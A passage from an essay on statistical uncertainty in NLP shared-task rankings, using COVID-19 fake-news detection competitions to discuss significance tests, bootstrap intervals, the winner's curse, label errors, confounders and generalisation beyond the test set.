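| 8 | dyh930610 | 98.36 | 35 | 7 |
| 9 | abhishek17276 | 98.32 | 36 | 8 |
| 10 | souryadipta | 98.32 | 36 | 8 |

Only eight posts separate first place from tenth. Four more teams made 36 errors but are listed in places 12 to 15, below a team with 37, apparently because of a mistake in the published table.

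### The standard error of a score

If the organisers had collected another 2,140 posts in the same way, the winner's error count would probably have differed from 28. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies from one such test set to the next. For an accuracy of p on n posts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the winner, this is √(0.9869 × 0.0131 / 2,140) ≈ 0.0025, which is a quarter of a percentage point, or about five posts.

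A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If researchers calculated such an interval for each of many test sets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's long-run accuracy. The winner's interval runs from 98.2% to 99.2%, or from about 38 errors to 18, and includes the scores of all 15 teams that Patwa and colleagues list.

The formula assumes that the posts are independent, and here they probably are not. If a test set contains twenty nearly identical bulletins from one health agency, a system will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, so they provide little more information than one bulletin would. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

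Many of the other competitions had much smaller test sets. With the 418 English tweets at NLP4IF, a system with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points on each question. Averaging over the seven questions reduces this to about 0.6 points if the system's errors on them are unrelated, but the reduction is smaller if it gets the same tweets wrong on several questions. TOKOFOU's lead over the runner-up was 0.6 points.

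### Comparing two systems on the same posts

Checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. Each interval allows for the chance that the test set was unusually easy or hard, but all the teams at CONSTRAINT were scored on the same posts. A post that both systems get wrong lowers both scores and is no evidence about which system is better.

A paired comparison looks only at the posts on which the two systems differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it for language models, because it can reveal differences several times smaller than a comparison of separate scores can. For systems that are simply right or wrong on each post, the standard choice is McNemar's exact test:

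1. Count the posts that only system A got right and the posts that only system B got right.
2. Assume that the systems are equally good, so that each of these posts was as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction. This is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if it is below 0.05.

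Suppose CONSTRAINT's first- and tenth-ranked systems disagree on 12 posts, and the first-ranked one is right on 10 of them. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Twelve tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, of which 79 have two heads or fewer and another 79 have two tails or fewer, so the p-value is 158/4,096, or 0.039.

The gap between the two systems is eight posts, but the published scores do not show on how many posts they disagree. The p-value depends heavily on that number:

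| Only the winner right | Only the tenth team right | Posts in dispute | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 14 | 0.057 |
| 19 | 11 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 28 | 64 | 0.38 |

The difference is significant only if the systems disagree on 12 posts or fewer, which means they would have to share at least 26 of the winner's 28 errors. This is possible because many of the top teams fine-tuned closely related models, but it seems like a lot of overlap for systems that two teams built separately. The organisers have every team's prediction file, so they could check this in minutes.

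A gap of five posts or fewer cannot be significant under this test, because the p-value is 0.0625 even if all five posts favour the same system. The test therefore cannot separate any two of the top seven teams, whatever their predictions. First and second place are one post apart, which always gives a p-value of 1.

Running the test nine times, once for each team below the winner, also makes a fluke more likely. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/9, or 0.0056. Even an 8–0 split has a p-value of 0.0078, which is above that threshold. After the correction, the winner is not significantly better than any other team in the top ten.

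The ten systems may still differ in quality, but the test set may be too small to show it. Suppose that first and tenth place disagree on 30 posts, and that the same rates hold in a larger test. The gap grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The gap would just reach significance with about 3,900 posts, and there would be an 80% chance of detecting it with about 7,900. If first and second place disagree on 21 posts, their gap would need about 170,000 posts just to reach significance.

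### Random seeds and the best of five runs

Scores depend on chance in training as well as in the choice of test posts. Fine-tuning a model like BERT involves random choices, such as the starting values of the new classification layer and the order of the training posts, so a model trained with a different random seed classifies some borderline posts differently.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* similarly distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which occurs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated answers to the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so at CONSTRAINT the additional chance variation came from training.

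The winning team's five runs, each a majority vote of three CT-BERT models, give some idea of how much scores varied. Glazkova and colleagues report the scores and training details, while the errors and the last column are derived from the published ranking.

| Weighted F1 (%) | Errors | CONSTRAINT posts used for training | Other details | Place among all submissions | Team's place with this run alone |
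|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.69 | 28 | 8,560 | Three models, none held back | 1 | 1 |
| 98.51 | 32 | 7,560 | Best three of five models | 6 | 5 |
| 98.37 | 35 | 6,420 | Best three of five models | 11 | 7 |
| 98.32 | 36 | 6,420 | Same as the row above, with other seeds | 15 | 8 (tied) |
| 98.18 | 39 | 7,560 | Best three of five models, with outside data added | 25 | 15 or lower |

The winner's five runs range from 28 to 39 errors, a wider spread than across the whole top ten, so it mattered a great deal which run counted. Under the last-submission rule in CONSTRAINT's call, the team would have scored 98.18%, if the file names follow the order of submission. Other teams' last runs would have counted too, so the team's rank under that rule can't be determined.

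Counting only a team's best run raises its score even when all its runs are equally good. Suppose the scores of five runs are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The highest score will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With two runs, the number WNUT allowed, it will be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

The winner's five scores have a mean of 98.41% and a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Counting only the best of the five is therefore expected to add about 0.2 points over their mean, or roughly five posts, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. Other teams could also submit five runs, so much of this gain may cancel out in the ranking. But a team that submitted once did not gain from this, and a team with five nearly identical runs gained less than one that tried five different approaches.

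The estimate of 0.2 points probably overstates the role of luck, because the runs also differed in design. Among the four runs without outside data, those trained on more posts made fewer errors. The two trained on 6,420 posts made 35 and 36 errors, the one trained on 7,560 made 32, and the one trained on 8,560 made 28. More training data usually helps, so part of the best run's advantage may well be real, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

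Only two runs, which scored 98.37% and 98.32%, used the same design with different seeds, and their scores differed by one post. This suggests that the seed has little effect on an ensemble of three models, but one pair of runs is weak evidence. Even if the seed alone produced a standard deviation of four posts, two runs would differ by at most one post about a fifth of the time.

### The bootstrap

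The standard error formula above works for accuracy, but there is no equally simple formula for F1 or a correlation. The bootstrap avoids the need for one by treating the test set as a stand-in for all the posts it might have contained, and drawing new test sets from it. Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, apply it to shared tasks like this:

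1. Keep each test item together with its gold label and every team's prediction for it.
2. Draw items at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some items appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Score every team on the new set, and calculate the difference between the original winner and each other team.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
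5. Use the spread of the results to make a 95% interval for each score and each difference. If the interval for a difference contains zero, the test does not establish which system is better.

Organisers need only the prediction files for this. One example is VaxxStance 2021, in which teams classified the stance of Basque and Spanish tweets towards the anti-vaccine movement. The table compares the best runs of the winning team, WordUp, and the runner-up, MultiAztertest.

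| Language | Test tweets | WordUp's F1 | MultiAztertest's F1 | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 694 | 0.809 (0.773 to 0.844) | 0.741 (0.699 to 0.781) | 0.021 to 0.115 |
| Basque | 312 | 0.573 (0.503 to 0.640) | 0.502 (0.429 to 0.573) | −0.015 to 0.158 |

In Spanish, the two teams' separate intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference does not contain zero. Someone who looked only at the separate intervals might have missed a significant difference. The gap in Basque is slightly larger, but the test set has fewer than half as many tweets, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

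For CONSTRAINT, the bootstrap should give about the same result as McNemar's test. If the first and tenth systems disagree on 30 posts, their eight-post gap has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5 posts. The 95% interval is then about −3 to 19 posts.

### Rankings that show ties and uncertainty

Some organisers now include ties in the official ranking. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting how human annotators disagree. The organisers compared systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test for items with graded scores. The test orders the items by the size of the difference between two systems and checks whether the larger differences mostly favour one of them.

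Every system that was not significantly different from the best one shared first place. The first system that was significantly different started a new group, and the organisers compared the systems below it with that one. This method can put systems with similar scores in different groups. In the sarcasm task, where a lower score is better, Opt-ICL (0.746) and DeMeVa (0.792) shared first place, while McMaster (0.803) came third. DeMeVa's score is much closer to McMaster's than to Opt-ICL's, but the organisers compared McMaster only with Opt-ICL, the best system in the first group.

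Shared ranks can also change the overall result. LeWiDi averaged each team's ranks over four datasets, which put DeMeVa second with 2.75 and twinhter third with 3. If the organisers had ranked the raw scores without testing for ties, DeMeVa would have averaged 3.75 and twinhter 3, swapping their places. A ranking that allows for ties is easier to defend than one based on tiny differences, but still depends on somewhat arbitrary rules.

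Organizers can also keep the ranking and publish its uncertainty. In SHROOM-Visions 2026, teams built systems to find which parts of an AI model's answer about a picture were unsupported by the picture. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the teams on 25,000 bootstrap samples. TÜRKSAT came first in English with a score of 0.433, but its 95% rank interval ran from 1 to 10. The runner-up, vroom-vroom, scored 0.425 and beat TÜRKSAT in 45% of the samples.

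I take the 45% to be the chance that the lower-placed team wins, as defined in the captions of the results tables. The accompanying text defines it as the chance that the higher-placed team wins, but then the leader would lose more often than not to a team with a lower score, which would be strange.

The published intervals also look far too wide. The baseline marks nothing as wrong, so its English score of 0.155 is the share of answers with no marked errors. With 1,201 answers in the English test set, the standard error formula gives an interval of about 0.135 to 0.175. The published interval is 0.03 to 0.30, more than six times as wide. Perhaps the bootstrap samples contained far fewer answers than the test set, or the organisers drew related answers in large groups.

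If the intervals are too wide, TÜRKSAT's rank is much more certain than "1 to 10" suggests. Its lead of 0.008 over vroom-vroom would still be small enough to be due to chance, but the tenth-placed team was 0.109 behind. Vázquez and colleagues' advice not to read much into small differences holds either way.

Resampling also cannot show how teams would rank on a different kind of test item. SHROOM-Visions included randomly selected model answers and answers with errors that people wrote on purpose. On one measure for Chinese, the correlation between the team rankings on these two parts was only 0.575.

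### The winner's curse

The top score in a large field is likely to overstate how good the system is. When many systems are about equally good, the one that comes first has usually won partly by luck, and it would tend to score a little lower on a new test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much chance inflates the winning score on 14 language model benchmarks. They use a bootstrap with samples smaller than the test set, because the ordinary bootstrap can be unreliable when systems are nearly tied. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, each sample has 268. For each sample, they measure how much higher the top system scored there than on the full test. They then average this excess over the samples and scale it down to match the full test size.

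The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%, which fell to 78.3% after correcting for the inflation. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

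The order is also uncertain. In the same samples, the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed system came first 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group. The leading group had more than one member on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

To check the correction, they ranked the systems on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for contamination, repeated submissions or variation between runs of the same model. It can also overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

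A rough calculation suggests that the winner's curse could account for the whole lead at CONSTRAINT. If the top ten systems were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 30 posts, luck alone would put the best about six posts ahead of the ten's average. The actual winner was only about four posts ahead. The comparison is inexact because the ten were already the best of 166 teams.

Xu and colleagues calculate that a test set must be about four times as large to halve the inflation, because the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

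### Errors in the gold labels

The methods above all assume that the gold labels are correct. If 1% of CONSTRAINT's test labels were wrong, about 21 posts would be mislabeled, compared with the winner's 28 errors. A system that judged every post correctly would then score 99%.

A wrong label on a test post does not affect the gap between two systems that give the same answer. If their answers differ, one gets credit for a mistake and the other loses credit for a correct answer, so fixing the label changes the gap by two posts. One such fix could swap first and second place at CONSTRAINT, and four could erase the winner's lead over tenth place.

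Researchers have found this problem in a task where systems choose the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) rechecked a test set of 4,917 items that others had already corrected once. They used several models to find 363 suspicious labels, which three lexicographers then reviewed independently. A new label needed support from at least two of them. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

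The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected set, making about 214 errors, and the review had changed almost that many labels. The top three model families were statistically tied in paired tests. The lexicographers reviewed only labels that differed from models' answers, so the corrections may favour answers that language models tend to give. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and checked whether scores also improved for models that weren't used to select the labels.

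Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, study BIRD, a benchmark with far more errors. It tests whether a system can turn an ordinary question into a database query. The researchers checked 200 of its reference answers by hand and found 34% wrong. They then built an automatic checker that compares each reference answer with queries from four language models, and used it to estimate that about 37% of the 1,534 answers in the development set are wrong.

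They calculate how much this could affect the ranking in the worst case, assuming that each of 564 wrong answers can shift the gap between two systems by two questions in a random direction. Such shifts partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of 2√564, or about 47.5 questions, which is 3.1% of the development set. For 95% confidence, a lead has to exceed 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points. The first-placed system does not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

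The real threshold is probably lower, because many wrong labels affect two similar systems in the same way. At CONSTRAINT, for example, a wrong label can change the gap between two systems only if they disagree on that post. If they disagree on 30 posts and three of those have wrong labels, the gap typically shifts by 2√3, or about 3.5 posts. That is less than the gap between first and tenth place, but more than the gap between first and fifth.

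Label errors can also be systematic, in which case they do not cancel out. CONSTRAINT's training and test labels came from the same process, so a system could gain points by learning to call a fact-checker's accurate description of a hoax "fake". Zhou and colleagues found a possible sign of something similar in BIRD, where rankings on the development set and the hidden test set agree more closely than their noise model predicts. This could mean that both sets contain the same kinds of label errors, though they note that their model may instead overestimate the noise.

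### Prizes and large gaps

A one-post lead is enough to award a prize, but it is very weak evidence that the winner's system is better than the runner-up's. Organisers can reasonably argue that a competition only needs a clear rule for choosing a winner. An election can be won by a single vote, even if a second ballot might have gone the other way. The prizes at CONSTRAINT were small, so it would have done little harm if the second-best system had won. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues present their method as an addition to choosing the winner by score.

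Large gaps are much stronger evidence of a real difference. CONSTRAINT's word-based baseline scored 93.3%, with 143 errors to the winner's 28. Even if the two systems had no errors in common, the p-value for that split would be far below one in a billion. The gap would also remain after removing five posts for the best-of-five rule and correcting 21 wrong labels, even if every correction favoured the baseline.

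The same test can separate the winner from many teams that did much better than the baseline. In a single comparison, a team with 46 or more errors (a score of about 97.85% or less) is significantly worse than the winner, regardless of how its errors overlap with the winner's.

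## What a rank shows about the method behind it

A ranking orders whole systems, but most readers want to know which method to use. Getting from one to the other takes an argument like this:

1. System A scored higher than system B.
2. The gap is real, so A would probably also win on another test set of the same kind.
3. A used method M and B did not.
4. No other difference between A and B explains the gap.
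5. Therefore M is the better method.

Many gaps at the top of these rankings could be due to chance, so they can't show that method M is better. Even a real gap between teams A and B is weak evidence for M if nobody knows what the teams did, or if they also differed in other ways. Two teams usually differ in several ways, such as how they clean the text, what data they train on, which settings they choose and how much time they spend. Any of these differences is a confounder if it, rather than M, could have produced the gap.

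### The top of the WNUT ranking

The WNUT results appear to clearly favor CT-BERT. The table combines the results of Nguyen and colleagues with the description of the seventh-placed system in *EdinburghNLP at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (Maveli, 2020).

| Place | Team | F1 | Errors on 2,000 tweets | Model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NutCracker | 0.9096 | 170 | CT-BERT | yes |
| 1 | NLP_North | 0.9096 | 172 | CT-BERT | no |
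| 3 | UIT-HSE | 0.9094 | 172 | CT-BERT | yes |
| 4 | #GCDH | 0.9091 | 175 | CT-BERT | no |
| 5 | Loner | 0.9085 | 176 | CT-BERT | no |
| 6 | Phonemer | 0.9037 | 184 | CT-BERT | yes |
| 7 | EdinburghNLP | 0.9011 | 192 | RoBERTa, XLNet, BERTweet | yes |

Three of the top six systems used an ensemble. Their average F1 is 0.9076, compared with 0.9091 for the other three, so the ranking is no evidence that ensembles helped. It doesn't show that ensembles are useless either, because the systems differed in other ways. NutCracker's system, for example, also used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs slightly altered to make it fail. NutCracker's single models may also have been weaker than NLP_North's, with the ensemble making up the difference.

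The case for CT-BERT is better, but its users could also have filled the top places simply because many teams chose it. If the choice of model made no difference and 40 of the 55 teams had used CT-BERT, its users would take all of the top six places 13% of the time. With only 20 teams using it, that would happen about 0.1% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many teams used it. At least one team further down also worked with the model. *CIA_NITT at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020) describes two systems, one of them based on CT-BERT, and the team came 24th with 0.8887. A team that had found a specialised model only a few months old may also have been more careful in other ways.

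The dates of the tweets are another possible confounder. CT-BERT was pre-trained on tweets from 12 January to 16 April 2020, and the WNUT tweets date from March to June, so the pre-training data may include some of the test tweets, though without their labels. Scoring the teams separately on tweets from after 16 April would show whether this mattered.

### Comparisons within one team

A team that tries several models on the same data removes many of these confounders. Møller, van der Goot and Plank (2020), in *NLP North at WNUT-2020 Task 2*, did this with the 1,000 development tweets.

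| System | Weighted F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network on fixed word vectors | 75.52 |
| Two-layer network on fixed word vectors | 78.05 |
| Linear SVM on words, word pairs and strings of 5–6 characters | 83.64 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 89.59 |
| BERT, base size | 89.86 |
| CT-BERT | 92.19 |
| Majority vote of CT-BERT, RoBERTa and BERT | 89.99 |
| Average of the same three models' probabilities | 88.19 |
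| Random forest trained on the predictions of all the models | 91.67 |

Møller and colleagues conclude that pre-training on text about the topic was crucial. RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more general text than BERT but scored no higher, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the amount. But CT-BERT is built on the large version of BERT, which has about three times as many parameters as the base version. The gain of 2.3 points could therefore come from the extra pre-training on tweets, the larger model or both. Møller and colleagues report no result for the obvious control, BERT-large without the extra tweets.

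Their test of ensembles is also narrower than it looks. In the majority vote, two weaker models can overrule CT-BERT, so the result shows that adding weaker models did not help, but not whether several CT-BERT models would do better than one. Averaging the probabilities gave a lower score than any of the averaged models got alone, which is unusual and may point to a technical problem. Still, the team used its two official runs well, submitting CT-BERT alone and the random forest ensemble. They scored 90.96% and 90.54% respectively on the hidden test set, a gap of roughly eight tweets. That gap is too small to show that the ensemble was worse, but if the ensemble did help, the gain was too small to detect and would hardly justify the extra work.

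Glazkova and colleagues, the winning team at CONSTRAINT, published a similar comparison of their candidate systems, scored on the 2,140 validation posts by F1 for the fake class. The error counts below are estimates that assume each system flagged about as many posts as were actually fake.

| Model | Text cleaning | F1 (%) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | word counts | 88.39 | 237 |
| BERT, base size | lower case | 96.75 | 66 |
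| RoBERTa, large | lower case | 97.62 | 49 |
| RoBERTa, large | lower case; no hashtags, links or emoji | 95.79 | 86 |
| CT-BERT, large | lower case | 98.07 | 39 |
| CT-BERT, large | lower case; markers for links and user names, words for emoji | 97.87 | 43 |
| CT-BERT, large | lower case; markers for links, words for emoji | 98.42 | 32 |

The fairest comparison is between CT-BERT and RoBERTa on the same lower-case text, because both models are large. CT-BERT made about ten fewer errors. Changes to text cleaning alone shifted CT-BERT's error count by up to eleven, so cleaning mattered about as much as the choice between these two models. RoBERTa was not tested with the cleaning that worked best for CT-BERT, so comparing their best results, 98.42% for CT-BERT and 97.62% for RoBERTa, probably overstates CT-BERT's advantage.

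CT-BERT closed 23% of the gap between BERT-base's score and 100% at WNUT, and 19% of the gap between RoBERTa-large's score and 100% at CONSTRAINT, so by this measure the two teams' results agree fairly well. Glazkova and colleagues also cite a "marginal improvement" of 10–30% over BERT-large on five other datasets, which appears to be the same kind of figure. CT-BERT and BERT-large are the same size, so the extra tweets CT-BERT was trained on probably do account for some of its advantage.

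The gain over a simple method depends on how good that method is. Glazkova and colleagues' SVM used plain word counts, after removing punctuation and common words, and CT-BERT's best version made about 205 fewer errors than it did. The organisers' SVM used TF-IDF and made only 143 errors on a test set of the same size. Compared with an SVM that good, CT-BERT's best version made only about 111 fewer errors. *#GCDH at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020) reports that its transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, beat its SVM and another simple classifier by more than 0.1 in F1. Møller and colleagues' SVM was only about six points behind BERT, though on a different measure and set of tweets. They had tried every length of word and character sequence from one to seven for their SVM, which they say added about two points.

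The CONSTRAINT winner's best run had a confounder too, because the team trained it on the validation posts as well as the training posts. Its lead over the team's runs without the validation posts was about as large as its lead over the tenth-placed team. Someone comparing the two teams could easily credit the model's design for a lead that came from the extra data.

### The 2021 news task

In CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A, by contrast, the gap between first and second place was far too large to be luck. NoFake had a macro F1 of 0.838 and the runner-up had 0.514, a difference almost as large as that between second place and 22nd. NoFake classified about 302 of the 354 articles correctly, and the runner-up about 190.

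*NoFake at CheckThat! 2021* (Kumari, 2021) describes how the team's only member trained a BERT model on the organisers' 900 articles and 206,432 more from about 100 fact-checking websites. The additional data is the most likely cause of NoFake's lead, since many other teams used BERT or its variants and none came close. Kumari writes that the data improved performance but gives no score without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

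The extra articles may have helped by teaching the model what false news tends to look like, which would be useful on new articles. Or they may have included fact-checks of the test articles or of the same claims, so that training on them would have given the model some of the answers. The test articles came from 11 fact-checking sites, including PolitiFact, and Kumari also collected articles from PolitiFact. The paper reports no check for overlap, and it notes that different sites often check the same claim.

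NoFake's lead did not carry over to a companion task, Task 3B, which asked for the topic of an article, such as health or crime. Nakov and colleagues report a score of 0.855 for NoFake, just behind NITK_NLP with 0.881, although NITK_NLP scored only 0.449 on truth. If NoFake had simply been much better at training BERT, it should have stood out on topics as well, but its advantage appeared only where the answers were fact-checkers' verdicts. This fits both explanations of how the data helped, but leaked answers would more easily explain why the lead was so large. Removing every fact-check that matches a test article and training again would show which explanation is right.

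Anyone else would find this hard to do from the paper, which gives learning rates of both 0.00002 and 0.001, and training lengths of three, four and 200 passes through the data. It also mentions separate models for "videos" and "comments", which were not part of the task.

### Similar systems with very different scores

The name of a method leaves out much of what determines its score. In the 2022 edition of the news task, a system described as "a fine-tuned BERT" could have come first or near the bottom. Köhler and colleagues found that most teams had fine-tuned a transformer, yet the English scores ranged from 0.117 to 0.339. They suggest that the settings or the exact choice of language model made the difference. The winner, iCompass, used an ordinary base-size BERT but processed the title and the body separately, and the baseline that most teams failed to beat was also a base-size BERT.

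A competition on fake news in Urdu seemed to reverse the usual ranking of methods. *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (Amjad, Butt and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear SVM using three-word sequences won with a macro F1 of 0.679. The best transformer in the published table, the Indian-language model MuRIL, scored 0.610, below the organisers' decision tree at 0.651. Amjad and colleagues conclude that classical models perform better than large neural networks.

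The detailed results make that doubtful. The test had 200 real and 100 fake articles, and the SVM classified only about four more of them correctly than MuRIL did. MuRIL flagged 25 articles as fake, 24 of them correctly. The SVM flagged about 53, 40 of them correctly. MuRIL's threshold for flagging an article was evidently very high, and the many fake articles it missed sharply lowered its macro F1. A lower threshold might have changed the ranking without any change to the model.

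### Missing and accidental results

Some results can't support any conclusion about methods because nobody described the system. For example, the summary of the Bulgarian systems at NLP4IF by Shaar and colleagues starts with the runner-up because the winning system wasn't described. In the Urdu competition, 18 teams took part and 11 described their systems. The lowest macro F1 among those 11 was 0.449, but the lowest among all submissions was 0.296, which suggests that the worst systems were less likely to be described. If the same happened at WNUT, the lower half of the table may include poor CT-BERT systems that nobody described.

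Competitions treated late submissions differently. At NLP4IF, iCompass would have come second in Arabic, but the organisers left it out of the ranking because it submitted late. In CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A, the top three teams all submitted late, but the organisers ranked them because their submissions arrived before the results came out. Under NLP4IF's rule, first place in Task 3A would have gone to a system with a macro F1 of 0.468.

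A method can also be missing from a ranking because of a clerical mistake, such as uploading the wrong file. WNUT's organisers saved a misnamed file from exclusion, but other organisers did not or could not correct such mistakes. In the 2022 news task, Köhler and colleagues rejected 7 of 32 English submissions and 8 of 16 German ones. Six of the eight rejected German files contained predictions for the English test.

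### One rank from several tasks

When a competition has several languages or questions, the organisers need a rule for combining the results. Four teams entered all five languages of CheckThat! 2021 Task 1A, on finding tweets worth fact-checking. The upper part of the table gives their mean average precision, as reported by Nakov and colleagues, and the lower part ranks them under different rules. The organisers published the two means, and the other two rules are applied here to the same scores.

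| | bigIR | UPV | TOBB ETU | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.615 | 0.548 | 0.575 | 0.658 |
| Bulgarian | 0.737 | 0.673 | 0.149 | 0.497 |
| English | 0.136 | 0.149 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Spanish | 0.496 | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.491 |
| Turkish | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.581 | 0.402 |
| **Place by plain mean** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Place by mean weighted by test size** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Place by median** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
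| **Place by win rate** | 1 | 3 (tied) | 2 | 3 (tied) |

The win rate is the share of rivals that a team beats, averaged over the languages. TOBB ETU finishes first, second, third or last, depending on the rule used to combine scores across languages. It had the best scores in Spanish and Turkish and a very poor one in Bulgarian. That one score pulls the plain mean down sharply, while the median doesn't depend on how low it was. If TOBB ETU had matched the simple baseline in Bulgarian, it would have come second by the plain mean.

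Comparing the teams in pairs does not settle the order either. bigIR beats each of the others in at least three of the five languages. But TOBB ETU beats UPV in three, UPV beats Accenture in three, and Accenture beats TOBB ETU in three. Any order of those three teams therefore puts one of them below a team it beats in most languages.

Rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. For every model in two large collections of language model tests, they calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put that model first, assuming that training on a dataset makes the model the best on it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median model needs 16 subjects if the ranking uses the plain mean and 44.5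 if it uses the win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures are 13 and 22. The median and pairwise majority rules are about as easy to exploit there as the mean, needing 12 tasks each.

A plausible reason is that the mean rewards the size of a gain. A model that jumps from 40% to 100% on a few tests can make up for being slightly worse on all the others. Under the win rate, once a model beats every rival on a test, a larger gain on that test adds nothing. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the win rate, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This gives limited protection, because a developer only needs a set that works. The win rate also makes honest comparisons less informative, because it treats a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.3.

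### What many attempts can show

Competitions still have an advantage over a single paper. The inventor of a method usually chooses what to compare it with, and may spend more time on it than on the alternatives. In a competition, dozens of teams work on the same data, and each tries to make its own approach work. When many teams use the same kind of model, some of their other differences average out.

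On short English posts, pre-trained transformers repeatedly beat classifiers based on word counts. All 36 WNUT teams that submitted papers used pre-trained language models, and within-team comparisons at WNUT and CONSTRAINT also favoured transformers. At NLP4IF, the five teams with papers on the English task all worked with transformers, and the four best of them beat the organisers' word-based baseline. The details of the winning systems are less consistent. At NLP4IF, dunder_mifflin came within 0.006 of the winning ensemble with one RoBERTa-based model and no specialised pre-training.

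The finding is weaker for long articles. The runner-up in the 2021 news task used word features, and the Urdu transformers did not beat simpler methods. Both tasks had only about a thousand training articles, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because NLP4IF had just 867 English training tweets. Article length and the amount of Urdu text in the models' pre-training probably mattered too.

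Organisers could learn more about methods by asking each team for a second run with one component removed. This would add little work, since most competitions already accept several runs. Møller and colleagues did nearly this within WNUT's limit of two runs, when they submitted CT-BERT with and without an ensemble.

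## Whether high-scoring systems detect false claims outside the test set

All the scores so far come from test posts that the organisers collected in the same way as the training posts. They don't show how well a detector works on posts from elsewhere, which anyone who wants to use one needs to know. In 2021, one CONSTRAINT team tested its systems on such posts, and its best system did worse than random guessing.

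### A second set of COVID-19 tweets

Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned five models on CONSTRAINT's training posts: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They trained each model with four loss functions, the formulas that set how heavily training penalises a mistake. One was standard, and the other three were meant to limit the damage from mislabelled posts.

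All 20 versions were tested on CONSTRAINT's test set and on 260 English pilot tweets from Alam and colleagues. Annotators had judged that 37 of the pilot tweets appeared to contain false information and that the other 223 did not.

RoBERTa-large with the standard formula had the best F1 on CONSTRAINT, 98.13%, but scored only 33.65% on the Alam tweets. The best of the 20 versions on those tweets, a BERT-large, reached 38.18%. The published scores imply that RoBERTa-large flagged 209 of the 260 tweets as fake, including all 37 that annotators thought false and 172 of the 223 others. Over five training runs tested on 200 of the tweets, its recall for fake tweets averaged 99% and its precision 17%.

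The systems also ranked differently on the two datasets. The version with the second-best score on CONSTRAINT came last on the Alam tweets, and the winner on the Alam tweets was 17th on CONSTRAINT. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.6. With only 20 closely related versions, this is weak evidence that a higher CONSTRAINT score predicts worse performance on other data, and it gives no reason to expect better performance.

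Bang and colleagues describe their scores as weighted F1, but the figures for the Alam tweets are macro F1. They report that RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning scored 46.24% on the 200 Alam tweets and 34.36% on CONSTRAINT, which are exactly the macro F1 scores of a program that always answers "real" (172/372 and 1,120/3,260). The difference matters because the same program would get a weighted F1 of about 79% on the Alam tweets.

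| System | CONSTRAINT, published F1 (%) | Alam tweets, published F1 (%) | Alam tweets, weighted F1 recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, all training posts | 98.13 | 33.65 | 36.2 |
| BERT-large, best of the 20 on the Alam tweets | 96.91 | 38.18 | 42.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, 64 selected training posts | 87.69 | 54.33 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, 64 random training posts | 89.09 | 45.45 | – |
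| RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned (always "real") | 34.36 | 46.24 | 79.5 |

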